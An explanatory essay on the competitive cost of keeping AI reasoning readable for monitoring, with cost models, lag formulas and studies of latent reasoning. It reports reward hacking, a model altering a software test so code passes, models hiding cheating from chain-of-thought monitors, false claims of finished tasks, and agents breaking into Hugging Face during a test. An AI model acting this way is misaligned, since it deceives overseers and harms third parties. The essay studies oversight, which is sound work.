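# The competitive cost of transparency measures for AI developers and its effect on coordination agreements

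## What are transparency measures, and why would a developer hesitate to adopt them alone?

In AI development, a transparency measure is any practice that lets a developer or outsiders see what a model is doing or how the company built it. Some are technical, such as keeping a model's reasoning in text that people can read. Others resemble ordinary corporate disclosure, such as publishing test results or giving outside auditors access to the company's systems. Every measure places some burden on the developer, who may fall behind if rivals do not adopt it too. What the developer loses this way is the measure's competitive cost. This cost matters to anyone who wants AI companies or governments to agree to keep models open to inspection, because a company that loses too much by keeping its promise has a reason to break it.

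Researchers have studied one measure far more than the rest, and that is keeping a model's written reasoning readable.

### How written reasoning lets people watch a model

A language model passes text through a fixed stack of layers to produce the next small piece of text. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer before, so one pass allows only a limited number of steps in a row. Researchers call this limit the model's depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even today's best models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass. A reasoning model therefore writes down an intermediate result, reads that text back in, and continues this way until it is ready to answer. The text it writes along the way is called its chain of thought.

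The notes are part of the model's reasoning. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during a pass, and it can return to the start only through the text the model has just written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. People can usually follow that text because models trained on vast amounts of human writing tend to use words the way humans do. The paper came out in July 2025 with an unusual list of authors. It included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and of independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, all writing as individuals and not for their employers.

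A model may write something incriminating in its chain of thought because developers reward answers that turn out to be correct and mostly leave the chain of thought ungraded. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a private space where a model can think what it likes without punishment. The model's final answers have to look helpful and harmless. An intention that training has removed from the answers can therefore still appear in the chain of thought.

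Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in their training, and an agent that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a model that wrote that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. A reviewer who saw only the edited file might have taken the change for a repair.

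These cases all concern monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In practice, people seldom review this evidence themselves. One AI model typically reviews the actions and reasoning text of another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

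OpenAI measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps with monitoring, using 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned longer were also easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is flattering the user.

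A chain of thought is an incomplete record of what happens inside a model, and how far to trust the record depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that must write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem and one that merely tends to write it down. Reasoning written in the second case still exposes some misbehaviour. A clean-looking chain of thought on an easy task is weak evidence of good behaviour, though, because the model could have done the relevant reasoning without writing it. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms all require long reasoning.

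### Why the position paper called the opportunity "fragile"

Nobody designed language models to be readable in this way. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), following Korbak and colleagues, attributes this readability to "good fortune rather than inevitability". The position paper called it "fragile" because ordinary development decisions could undo it.

The paper describes several ways this could happen. Training that rewards only correct answers does little to keep a model's written reasoning in legible English, and earlier experiments had found language models drifting away from it. A developer might also grade the reasoning, to make it shorter or less offensive, after which it may reveal less about how the model reached its decision. Even if the developer doesn't grade the reasoning, training the answers to look good may change it, because the same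 weights produce both. Developers could also switch to a design that relies less on written reasoning. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called a move of this kind "probably most worrying".

These designs use latent reasoning, which a model does in its internal numbers and never writes out. Researchers call it neuralese when it replaces written reasoning entirely. Methods for interpreting the numbers exist, but they do not yet give as much insight as reading text does.

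Recurrent depth is a smaller step in the same direction. A model with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, passes its data through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. It therefore does more reasoning per word and has less need to write out intermediate reasoning. Hashim explains that the commercial appeal is more performance from a smaller and cheaper model.

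Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that, as of late 2026, no developer had confirmed using full latent reasoning in a frontier model. Monitorability has eroded in milder ways, however. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that two of its large training runs had done no material damage to monitorability. Eleven months later, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, though this conclusion rests on two proxies that the team calls imperfect. At AISI, which tests leading models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, "some faster than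 we anticipated". By then, OpenAI had acknowledged a substantial decline in the monitorability of its GPT-6 Astra model.

While readable reasoning was a by-product of the standard way of building models, a developer could preserve it mostly by not changing that method. If reasoning becomes less readable as models improve, a developer that wants to keep it readable has to forgo some improvements.

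### Who benefits from each measure, and who pays

Keeping reasoning in readable text is mostly a decision about architecture. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, all else being equal. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) gives the example of a company that turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. That choice benefits the company's safety staff, its customers and anyone whom a misbehaving agent might have harmed. The company gives up some performance or efficiency, and may pass part of that loss on to customers through higher prices or slower answers. OpenAI found that a developer can also improve monitorability by using more computing power, running a smaller model for longer in place of a larger one.

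A developer that declines to train a model's reasoning to look good spends nothing on computing but gives up control over what the reasoning contains. Raw reasoning can be offensive or legally awkward, and it sometimes includes dangerous information. The obvious response is to keep it from the public, but then users lose access to it. Korbak and colleagues took no position on whether companies should show it to users. Publication would let users spot and report problems, but it would also push companies to clean up the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend publication for the same reason. Declining to train on the reasoning may also make models less safe, since Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of this training would make models better behaved.

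Someone also has to run the monitors. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already do. Monitoring can benefit people outside the company whose models are monitored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, which combines readings of a model's internal activity with a review of its reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already knew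 about, but the margin is large.

The operator of the agents, who may be a customer rather than the developer, pays for monitoring them. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) count the costs of log storage, computing power for AI reviewers and the people who must look at each alert. They cite an increase of over 20 per cent in the cost of running a model, but this figure comes from Anthropic's filters on model outputs, so it is weak evidence of what it would cost to read models' reasoning.

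Publishing evaluations should be less of a burden. Developers already release system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, and Davies and Bearman argue that adding their five proposed measures of monitorability would take little extra work. When they checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose, no company reported all five, but each measure had been reported by at least one of them. Researchers and policymakers gain most from such figures, though rivals also learn whether a competitor is keeping its models readable. The main drawback is the damage that bad results do to a company's reputation, which a company that publishes nothing avoids. The figures also do not always show how a model will behave in use. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI concedes that a model may recognise a test and act differently because of it, which could make its scores look better or worse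 than they should.

Access for outside evaluators is the most far-reaching transparency measure. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, and time with the researchers and engineers responsible among what they may receive, depending on the evaluation. The public gets a check on claims it would otherwise have to trust, and the developer may learn of failures it had missed. But the developer gives up staff time and some secrecy, which has commercial value because competitors can use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models. Funding for the evaluators is still unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund its first embedded evaluator, Accenture,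 directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

### Why a developer might not go first

With most of these measures, the developer bears much of the burden while others get much of the benefit. That alone might make a company hesitate, and competition gives it another reason to. Delaney and colleagues describe a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models monitorable, yet each might decline to do so "for fear of being outcompeted". They expected the pressure to come from models that match today's performance at lower cost by reasoning in something other than human language.

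On a street of restaurants, one case of food poisoning can frighten diners away from all of them. Every owner would gladly install a glass wall that lets diners see into the kitchen if the others did the same, because the whole street would be safer and busier. But the glass takes up room for tables, and cooks who can't skip steps work more slowly. An owner who installs it alone has to charge more than the restaurant next door, and most diners can't taste the difference, so each owner waits for the others.

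Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks responsible practices can help a company recruit and can spread to its competitors. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. If he is right, going first brings a benefit that offsets part of the loss. Amodei is not a neutral source, though, and in the same essay he says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A good reputation also depends on practices that outsiders can see, and they can't easily see the architecture of an unreleased model. OpenAI drew heavy scrutiny when it reported Astra's reduced monitorability but still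 released the model, and Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

Delaney and colleagues argue that most leading developers appear to regard monitorability as important, but that each may hesitate to preserve it without assurance that competitors will do the same. If all of them published the same measures, each could see what the others were doing. A developer with enough to gain might still drop the measure, though, because seeing rivals keep it does not reduce what the developer itself gives up. Delaney and colleagues therefore say the choice between voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements should depend on the size of the "monitorability tax", their term for what developers give up to keep models monitorable. One of the report's co-authors admitted in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that nobody could know how large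 this tax was until models without readable reasoning overtook those with it.

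## How is the competitive cost defined?

Researchers have used "monitorability tax" for at least three different quantities. A developer can face a large tax under one definition and almost none under another, so anyone measuring it first has to choose a definition. All three quantities derive from an older idea, the alignment tax.

### The alignment tax

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people want, and an alignment tax is any extra cost this work brings. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike divides these costs into lost performance, development expenses and delay before release.

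OpenAI ran into the loss of performance with InstructGPT, an early model that it trained to follow instructions. The first version did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. A drop in test scores doesn't show what the loss is worth, though, so Leike proposes measuring it in computing power. He asks how much more the aligned model must use at inference, the stage when a model is answering users, to perform as well as the unaligned one. A company that always has to generate two answers and keep the better one pays a tax of 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent. (It comes to 30 per cent if the attempt that the company would have made anyway is one of the four.)

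Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. As for delay, OpenAI took about nine months to do the alignment training for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could reuse enough data and code to finish in three months.

A transparency measure can impose all of these costs, including delay, because testing monitorability before a release takes time. Kokotajlo (2020) makes a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*: a system can be less capable than its rivals, more expensive, or later to arrive.

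### Three meanings of "monitorability tax"

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used the phrase for the gains that a developer gives up by not training on a model's chain of thought. The OpenAI team trained a model to repair software and rewarded it when the code passed its tests. In another run, the model earned its reward only if a monitor reading its chain of thought also found nothing suspicious. This second model solved more tasks honestly throughout training and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and its chain of thought no longer revealed the cheating. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid training on the chain of thought and forgo the improvement.

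Early in training, the improvement came with no increase in cheating. A developer that knew when the reasoning stopped being informative could stop there and keep the gain. The team could identify that point only because it had built tasks on which a program could detect the cheating. In ordinary training, developers have no such measure, so they have to give up the harmless part of the gain along with the rest. Part of this tax therefore comes from not knowing when to stop, and better tests of monitorability would reduce it.

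Developers can achieve some of the goals of training on the chain of thought by other inexpensive means. For example, a company that wants to show users presentable reasoning can have a separate model write a summary. Baker and colleagues doubt that developers can so easily replace the capability improvements and cost savings this training offers, and they expect the tax to be slightly weaker models or more expensive inference. They also tried leaving the training unchanged and having the monitor reject suspicious answers, with up to 32 attempts per task. This raises inference costs, and midway through training the ordinary model often failed to produce any answer the monitor accepted.

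In OpenAI's December 2025 evaluation of monitorability, Guan and colleagues used the phrase for a narrower quantity, the extra inference compute that a developer uses when it runs a smaller, more readable model for longer in place of an equally capable larger one. This is close to how Leike measures an alignment tax. Baker and colleagues had in mind a developer that turns down an improvement to keep its model's reasoning readable, whereas Guan and colleagues had in mind one that uses extra compute to make its model more readable than it would otherwise be.

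Delaney and colleagues use the term for the developer's overall cost of preserving monitorability, which they weigh against the benefit to society. That cost includes losing customers to a rival with a cheaper, less readable design. Neither of the OpenAI definitions covers that loss.

Suppose a company sells a coding model that solves 60 per cent of a set of tasks, and that training on its chain of thought would have raised this to 62 per cent. Baker and colleagues would put the tax at two percentage points. The model is small and reasons at length, so it costs $130 million a year to run. A larger model that reasons briefly would also solve 60 per cent of the tasks but would cost $100 million, so Guan and colleagues would put the tax at 30 per cent. The company also spends $20 million a year on monitoring and earns $10 million less because its model is slightly weaker. With the extra $30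 million in running costs, the total is $60 million. The company loses another $90 million in profit from customers who move to a rival whose model reasons in its internal numbers and answers faster, which brings the overall cost to $150 million.

All three figures describe the same model. If the rival's product improves, the third figure rises but the first two don't change, because they compare the company's model only with other models it could have built. Whether $150 million is too much also depends on how much the public benefits. A government has good reason to make sure that companies keep readable reasoning if it prevents $1 billion of damage a year, but only a weak case if it prevents $50 million.

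Outsiders would struggle to calculate any of these figures for a real company, since only the company knows what its alternatives would have achieved. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies publish how they plan to trade performance against monitorability when they develop new architectures. Companies would also report roughly how much research computing and how many researchers they devote to designs that could allow much more latent reasoning. One proposed measurement is how much a change improves a model's abilities without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves the model overall. If the first improvement is unusually large, some of the added performance probably comes from reasoning that nobody can read.

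### Own cost and rivalry cost

The overall cost has two parts, and an agreement affects them very differently. A developer's own cost, *a*, is what the measure costs it even if every rival adopts the measure too. The rivalry cost, *r*, is the further loss it suffers because rivals have not. If a share *s* of its rivals adopt the measure, the developer loses

cost = *a* + *r*(1 − *s*)

The coding company's own cost is $60 million and its rivalry cost is $90 million. It loses $150 million if it acts alone, $105 million if half its rivals join it, and $60 million if all of them do.

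Leike describes both parts without naming them. Even a company with no competitors has reasons to avoid an alignment method that weakens its model or delays its release, because customers pay less for a weaker model and the company loses sales each day it waits. A company with competitors also loses the customers who switch to them. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and more people took up those two competitors. The products differed in other ways too, as Leike points out, so the case is only suggestive.

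An agreement works by raising *s*. Once every rival has adopted the measure, customers can't switch to a cheaper, less readable model, and the rivalry cost disappears. The company still has to run its smaller model for longer and pay for monitoring, whatever its rivals promise. If all the companies face similar expenses, they may be able to raise their prices together, but then their customers bear the cost. Companies could lower *a* by sharing monitoring tools or research, though this takes more than a promise to adopt the measure.

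The own cost also depends on timing. Redwood Research notes that a company loses less by abandoning a hard-to-monitor design early in its research than later. A developer loses little if it gives up an idea after a few small experiments, but it could lose a lot if it has already trained a large model and planned products around it.

The formula treats all rivals as equally important, which is seldom true. Under the formula, if nine of ten rivals adopt the measure, only a tenth of the rivalry cost remains. But if the tenth rival has an excellent model and customers can switch easily, it could take most of the $90 million. Leike considers switching costs particularly low for businesses that reach a model through an API, and he thinks that being even 10 per cent more expensive could lose a company many customers in the long run. It is therefore better to weight each rival by the sales it could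 take than to count rivals equally. An agreement among most developers may do little to reduce the cost if the one outside it is the closest competitor.

The competitive cost also depends on what the model is for. A company that uses a model only for internal safety research isn't using it to compete for customers, so it can tolerate a much higher tax. Leike gives the example of automated safety research that would cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000 per cent would raise this to only 11 per cent of the development cost. The argument is weaker for an internal model that also helps to build the company's next products, because a slower model could put the company behind its rivals.

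### What the developer gets back

Some of the benefits of transparency go to the developer and must be subtracted from the total. If they are worth *b*, the net cost is *a* + *r*(1 − *s*) − *b*.

Debugging is the best-documented benefit. A leading model that OpenAI was training found two ways to cheat on nearly every training task. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor reading the chain of thought caught 95 per cent of these cases, while one that saw only actions and final outputs caught 60 per cent. The first monitor also detected one of the two cheats before the human team did. OpenAI fixed the faulty tasks before training ended. A model that learns to pass tests without writing working code is a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to make these repairs, apart from safety.

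Customers may also pay more for a product they can trust. An alignment tax can even be negative. In OpenAI's comparisons, people on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, users notice immediately when a model follows instructions, and they are less likely to notice that its developer can read its reasoning, which many of them will never see. Trust is probably worth most to a developer whose customers, such as banks and hospitals, have to answer for mistakes themselves.

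The effect on legal liability is harder to predict. A company that reads its models' reasoning may prevent an accident, and if one happens anyway, its records may help show that it took reasonable care. But the same records could help a claimant prove that the company ignored a warning. Monitoring therefore lowers liability mainly for companies that act on what they find.

If these benefits are worth $80 million a year to the coding company, it has a net gain of $20 million when every rival adopts the measure and a net loss of $70 million when none does. It would therefore welcome an agreement but be reluctant to adopt the measure before its rivals. If the benefits were worth only $40 million, it would lose money even under an agreement that everyone kept, so it would have some reason to break the agreement even if its rivals complied.

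### Turning a handicap into a delay

Developers often think about competition in terms of time, so it helps to restate a handicap as a delay. If a readable design needs three times as much computing power in training as an unreadable one to reach the same capability, its handicap is 3x. The company can still reach that capability, but it must wait until it has three times the effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from using it more efficiently.

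If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g* to the power *t* over *t* years. A company with handicap *h* catches up with its rival's present position when that growth equals *h*, which gives

lag in years = ln(*h*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If computing power for training grows 5x a year and better algorithms add another 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. A 1.2x handicap then costs a little over three weeks, a 3x handicap about five months and a 10x handicap about ten months.

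These growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows 4x to 5x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a reduction of nearly 3x a year. The paper's range of five to fourteen months is equivalent to 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Combined with 5x growth in computing power, this gives total growth of 9x to 26x a year. Both estimates date from 2024, before reasoning models became common, and the pace of progress may have changed since.

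| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag from a 1.2x handicap | Lag from a 3x handicap | Lag from a 10x handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (no progress in algorithms) | 1.4 months | 8.2 months | 17.2 months |
| 9x | 1.0 month | 6.0 months | 12.6 months |
| 15x | 0.8 months | 4.9 months | 10.2 months |
| 26x | 0.7 months | 4.0 months | 8.5 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag, because the company needs less time to make up the same handicap. But raising growth from 9x to 26x a year cuts each lag by only about a third, so the size of the handicap matters far more than the exact growth rate.

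The calculation assumes that the handicap stays constant as models grow and that both companies improve at the same pace. If the unreadable design gains more from each increase in scale, the readable one falls further behind every year. The gap could also widen if the leader uses its better model to speed up its research. But a rich company could shorten the lag by immediately spending more on training, though few could afford ten times as much.

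This formula does not fit an inference handicap, such as the one that Guan and colleagues describe, because a model that needs 30 per cent more computing power for each answer can still be ready on the same day as its rival. Instead, the company charges more or earns less profit every time someone uses the model. The 10 per cent disadvantage that worries Leike would delay a company by about 13 days at 15x growth if it affected training, but it might gradually drive away a large part of the company's business if it permanently raised running costs.

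The two kinds of handicap overlap. Reasoning models write huge numbers of practice answers during training, so costlier inference also makes training more expensive. A company that is short of chips may also have to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Spending more money doesn't remove the wait while a model writes a long chain of thought one token at a time. Reporting an inference handicap as extra cost per task and extra waiting time is therefore usually more informative than converting it into months.

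Epoch AI found that the most capable model held its lead for a median of about seven weeks. At 15x growth, a training handicap of about 1.4x delays a model by that long. With a 1.2x handicap, a model that would have led for seven weeks arrives about three and a half weeks late and can still lead for the remaining three and a half. With a 3x handicap, it arrives 21 weeks late, and a better model will probably have appeared long before then. Falling behind need not be ruinous, since the lead has changed hands often and companies that lost it have gone on selling their models.

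How much a delay matters depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first system to pass some threshold improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that finished 100 days late would lose that race even if its system were twice as capable and half the price. A training handicap of 2.1x would cause that delay at 15x growth. He also imagines an economy that AI transforms gradually over several decades, with no single winner. Arriving 100 days late would hardly matter there, but a lasting disadvantage in price or performance could decide which designs survive.

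## How much does it cost to keep a model's reasoning readable?

Nobody has published a measurement of the full competitive cost of readable reasoning at a leading AI company. Researchers have measured parts of it, mostly on models they trained themselves. Their results are hard to combine because the studies compare readable reasoning with different alternatives: a larger model that thinks less, a model whose reasoning the developer has trained, or a model that reasons in its internal numbers instead of text.

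### Running a smaller model for longer

The most direct estimate comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 evaluation. The team trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much compute as the smallest in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then trained every model on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it thinks before answering. They could then compare a small model that thought for a long time with a large one that thought briefly but solved the same share of problems.

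To score monitorability, Guan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the output and judge whether it had some property, such as cheating on a test. They multiplied the share of cases with the property that this monitor caught by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly let pass. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and correctly passes 95 per cent of the other cases scores about 0.86. One that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because a monitor that never caught anything would score highly on a model that rarely cheated.

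The score sometimes overstates how many cases a monitor catches. In some tests, the researchers slip a hint into a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 25 per cent of the time by luck and 85 per cent of the time when it sees the hint. The hint must explain at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71 per cent of the hinted answers. A monitor that reports the hint's influence in 71 per cent of the hinted answers therefore gets full marks for catching cases. But if the model follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint explains 94 per cent of the hinted answers, so the monitor could miss a quarter of the real cases and still get full marks.

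Guan and colleagues found that a developer planning to run a large model at low effort could usually get the same capability, and better monitorability, from a smaller model at higher effort. OpenAI describes the drawback in two ways. The first is that the developer has to pay for more inference compute to get the same capability. The second is that the developer could have used that extra compute to let the large model think for longer, which would have given slightly more capability but a smaller improvement in monitorability. In its summary of the work, OpenAI calls this loss of capability small and the gain in monitorability large, but gives no overall percentage for either.

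The computing needed to write an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it writes. In a hypothetical example, a company replaces a model of 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens per answer with one of 25 billion that writes 6,000. The smaller model needs a quarter as much computing per token but writes six times as many tokens, so each answer takes 50 per cent more computing. Even if it writes twice as fast, the customer waits three times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, though it may matter more than the computing bill for a coding assistant that people sit and watch.

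The experiment has other weaknesses. The team trained each model only once, so luck could explain part of the pattern, and the medium-sized model's results noticeably didn't fit with the others. The capability tests also resembled the models' training tasks. A small model might do worse than its larger equivalent on unfamiliar tasks, in which case the tax would be higher.

I think the most important limit for competition is one that follows from the design of the comparison.

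The swap is available only to a developer that would otherwise run its large model at low effort. A company that already runs its largest model at the highest effort has no smaller model that can match it. On the hardest tasks, where customers probably pay most for a better model, it would have to accept a weaker product as well as higher costs.

Released models show a similar pattern, though less clearly. On the tests that didn't involve tools, o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was the most monitorable relative to the length of its reasoning, followed by GPT-5 and then the larger o3. These models differ in many ways besides size. The monitors were also all OpenAI models, and may have been better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models than that of models from other companies.

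A developer can also improve monitorability without replacing the model. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions about what they had just done, and let the monitor read the reasoning they wrote before replying. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. OpenAI calls the results preliminary, but the approach is attractive because the developer pays for it only when an answer needs a closer look. The developer can also let the monitor think for longer, which improves monitoring faster when the monitor can read the chain of thought.

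None of this helps much with misbehaviour that takes no reasoning, such as telling a simple lie. In one set of tests, Guan and colleagues gave models tasks they couldn't complete because the tools were broken, and some models claimed to have finished anyway. The team found that the monitor could not have caught some of these lies from the text. Spending more compute on a longer chain of thought may help very little in such cases.

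### Leaving the reasoning alone

Baker and colleagues measured what a developer gives up by making a different choice, refusing to train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning. In their coding experiment, training against the monitor increased the number of honest solutions but hid the cheating that remained. A developer that refuses may still get some of the same improvement by repairing the faulty tasks that made cheating possible. It loses the rest of the improvement, and one experiment on coding tasks can't show how large that loss is across everything a frontier model learns to do.

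Narrow training on the reasoning may do less harm. Guan and colleagues penalised a model about the size of o4-mini for mentioning any of three topics in its chain of thought. Monitorability fell slightly on one of their 13 evaluations and showed no general decline. They suspect the topics seldom came up during training, and they ran too few experiments to make strong claims. If the finding holds up, a rule against all training on the chain of thought would forbid some improvements that do little damage. A developer might still prefer the strict rule, since it can't easily tell in advance which improvements those are.

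Long reasoning is expensive, which gives companies another, more ordinary reason to interfere with it. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability while OpenAI trained o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the number of tokens the models used for reasoning. A developer that rewards brevity therefore saves money and probably loses some monitorability. If reasoning makes up 80 per cent of a model's output, and a rival halves it with no loss of quality, the rival's model writes 40 per cent fewer tokens. The company that left its model's reasoning alone would pay about two-thirds more for each answer.

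### Reasoning in numbers

Of the ways to keep reasoning readable, refusing to build models with latent reasoning could put a developer at the greatest disadvantage, because such models might be much more efficient. When a model writes a token, it picks one item from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, which conveys at most about 17 bits of information. Its internal state consists of thousands of numbers. A model that passed this state directly to its next step could, in principle, carry forward far more of its work.

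A fully latent model, which feeds its internal state back into itself, is slower to train because it has to finish one step before it can begin the next. In ordinary pretraining, a computer can process every word of a document at once because the whole text is already there. For now, a fully latent design may therefore be more expensive to develop than a readable one, even if it would be cheaper to run.

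*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) reports an early experiment with latent reasoning, called Coconut. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason in written steps and then gradually replaced those steps with internal states. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Coconut solved 34.1 per cent, against 42.9 per cent for the same model with written reasoning, but it needed only about a third as many steps. On a logic puzzle that required planning ahead, Coconut scored 97 per cent, against 77.5 per cent with written reasoning. GPT-2 is far too small for these results to show what would happen in a commercial product.

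Later teams turned to looped models, which still write text but do more computation before each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) presents Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. On most tests, Huginn did about as well as the first version of OLMo-7B, an ordinary model twice its size that was trained on roughly three times as much text. It did worse than later versions of OLMo that had better training data. Geiping and colleagues also trained a non-looped version of Huginn on the same data for the first 180 billion tokens, and the looped model was clearly better on the harder tasks.

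A team led by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained Ouro models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn was trained on. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that these models matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of tests.

When a looped model matches an ordinary model four or five times larger, most of the saving is in memory. Ouro passes its data through the same layers four times, so the 2.6-billion-parameter version does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of 10 billion. With all its loops running, Huginn performed like an ordinary model of 7 billion parameters but can use as much computing per token as one of 50 billion. The twin experiment doesn't show a saving in computing either, because the looped model did much more arithmetic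 than its twin of the same size. A developer that turns down looping may therefore need more memory to hold its model without needing much more computing to run it.

Reusing layers saves memory, which is expensive enough for the saving to matter. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a model with 100 layers, looped twice, that might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers and cost less to deploy. In 2026, OpenAI used this design, called recurrent depth, in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the benefit doesn't vanish at scale. We can't tell from OpenAI's choice how large the benefit is, and Huginn and Ouro are too small to settle the question.

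Because there is so little direct evidence, Delaney, a co-author of the IAPS report, informally polled people on how much more efficient latent reasoning would make AI systems by the time they reached human level. The median guess was 10x, but the guesses varied enormously, so the median is less precise than it looks. A 10x training handicap would mean the ten-month delay calculated earlier, and a 100x handicap would mean a delay of about 20 months. Policymakers can't use the poll to decide whether to plan for either of these or for something far smaller, because the respondents disagreed so widely and were guessing about designs that didn't yet exist, at an unknown date. The poll is reasonable evidence that some informed people take a very large handicap seriously, but not that the handicap will be 10x.

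### Losses that developers choose and losses that come with scale

These estimates all assume that a developer can keep its models readable if it pays enough. Two studies from late 2026 make that less certain. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined two properties that make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor: how well the model solves problems without writing anything down, and its ability to change what it writes in its chain of thought when told to, known as controllability. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers followed the changes in training from GPT-5 to Astra.

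Better pretraining improves the first property. Developers judge pretraining partly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presented further evidence of a strong correlation and called on all frontier developers to publish theirs.

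This loss comes with scale. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so a company can't avoid the loss by rejecting an optional feature. It would have to stop improving its base models or use weaker ones than it could build. If only models trained with a third as much compute passed a given test of monitorability, the company would face a 3x handicap, or about five months' delay at 15x annual growth. The handicap would increase if the largest model that could pass stayed the same size while rivals kept scaling.

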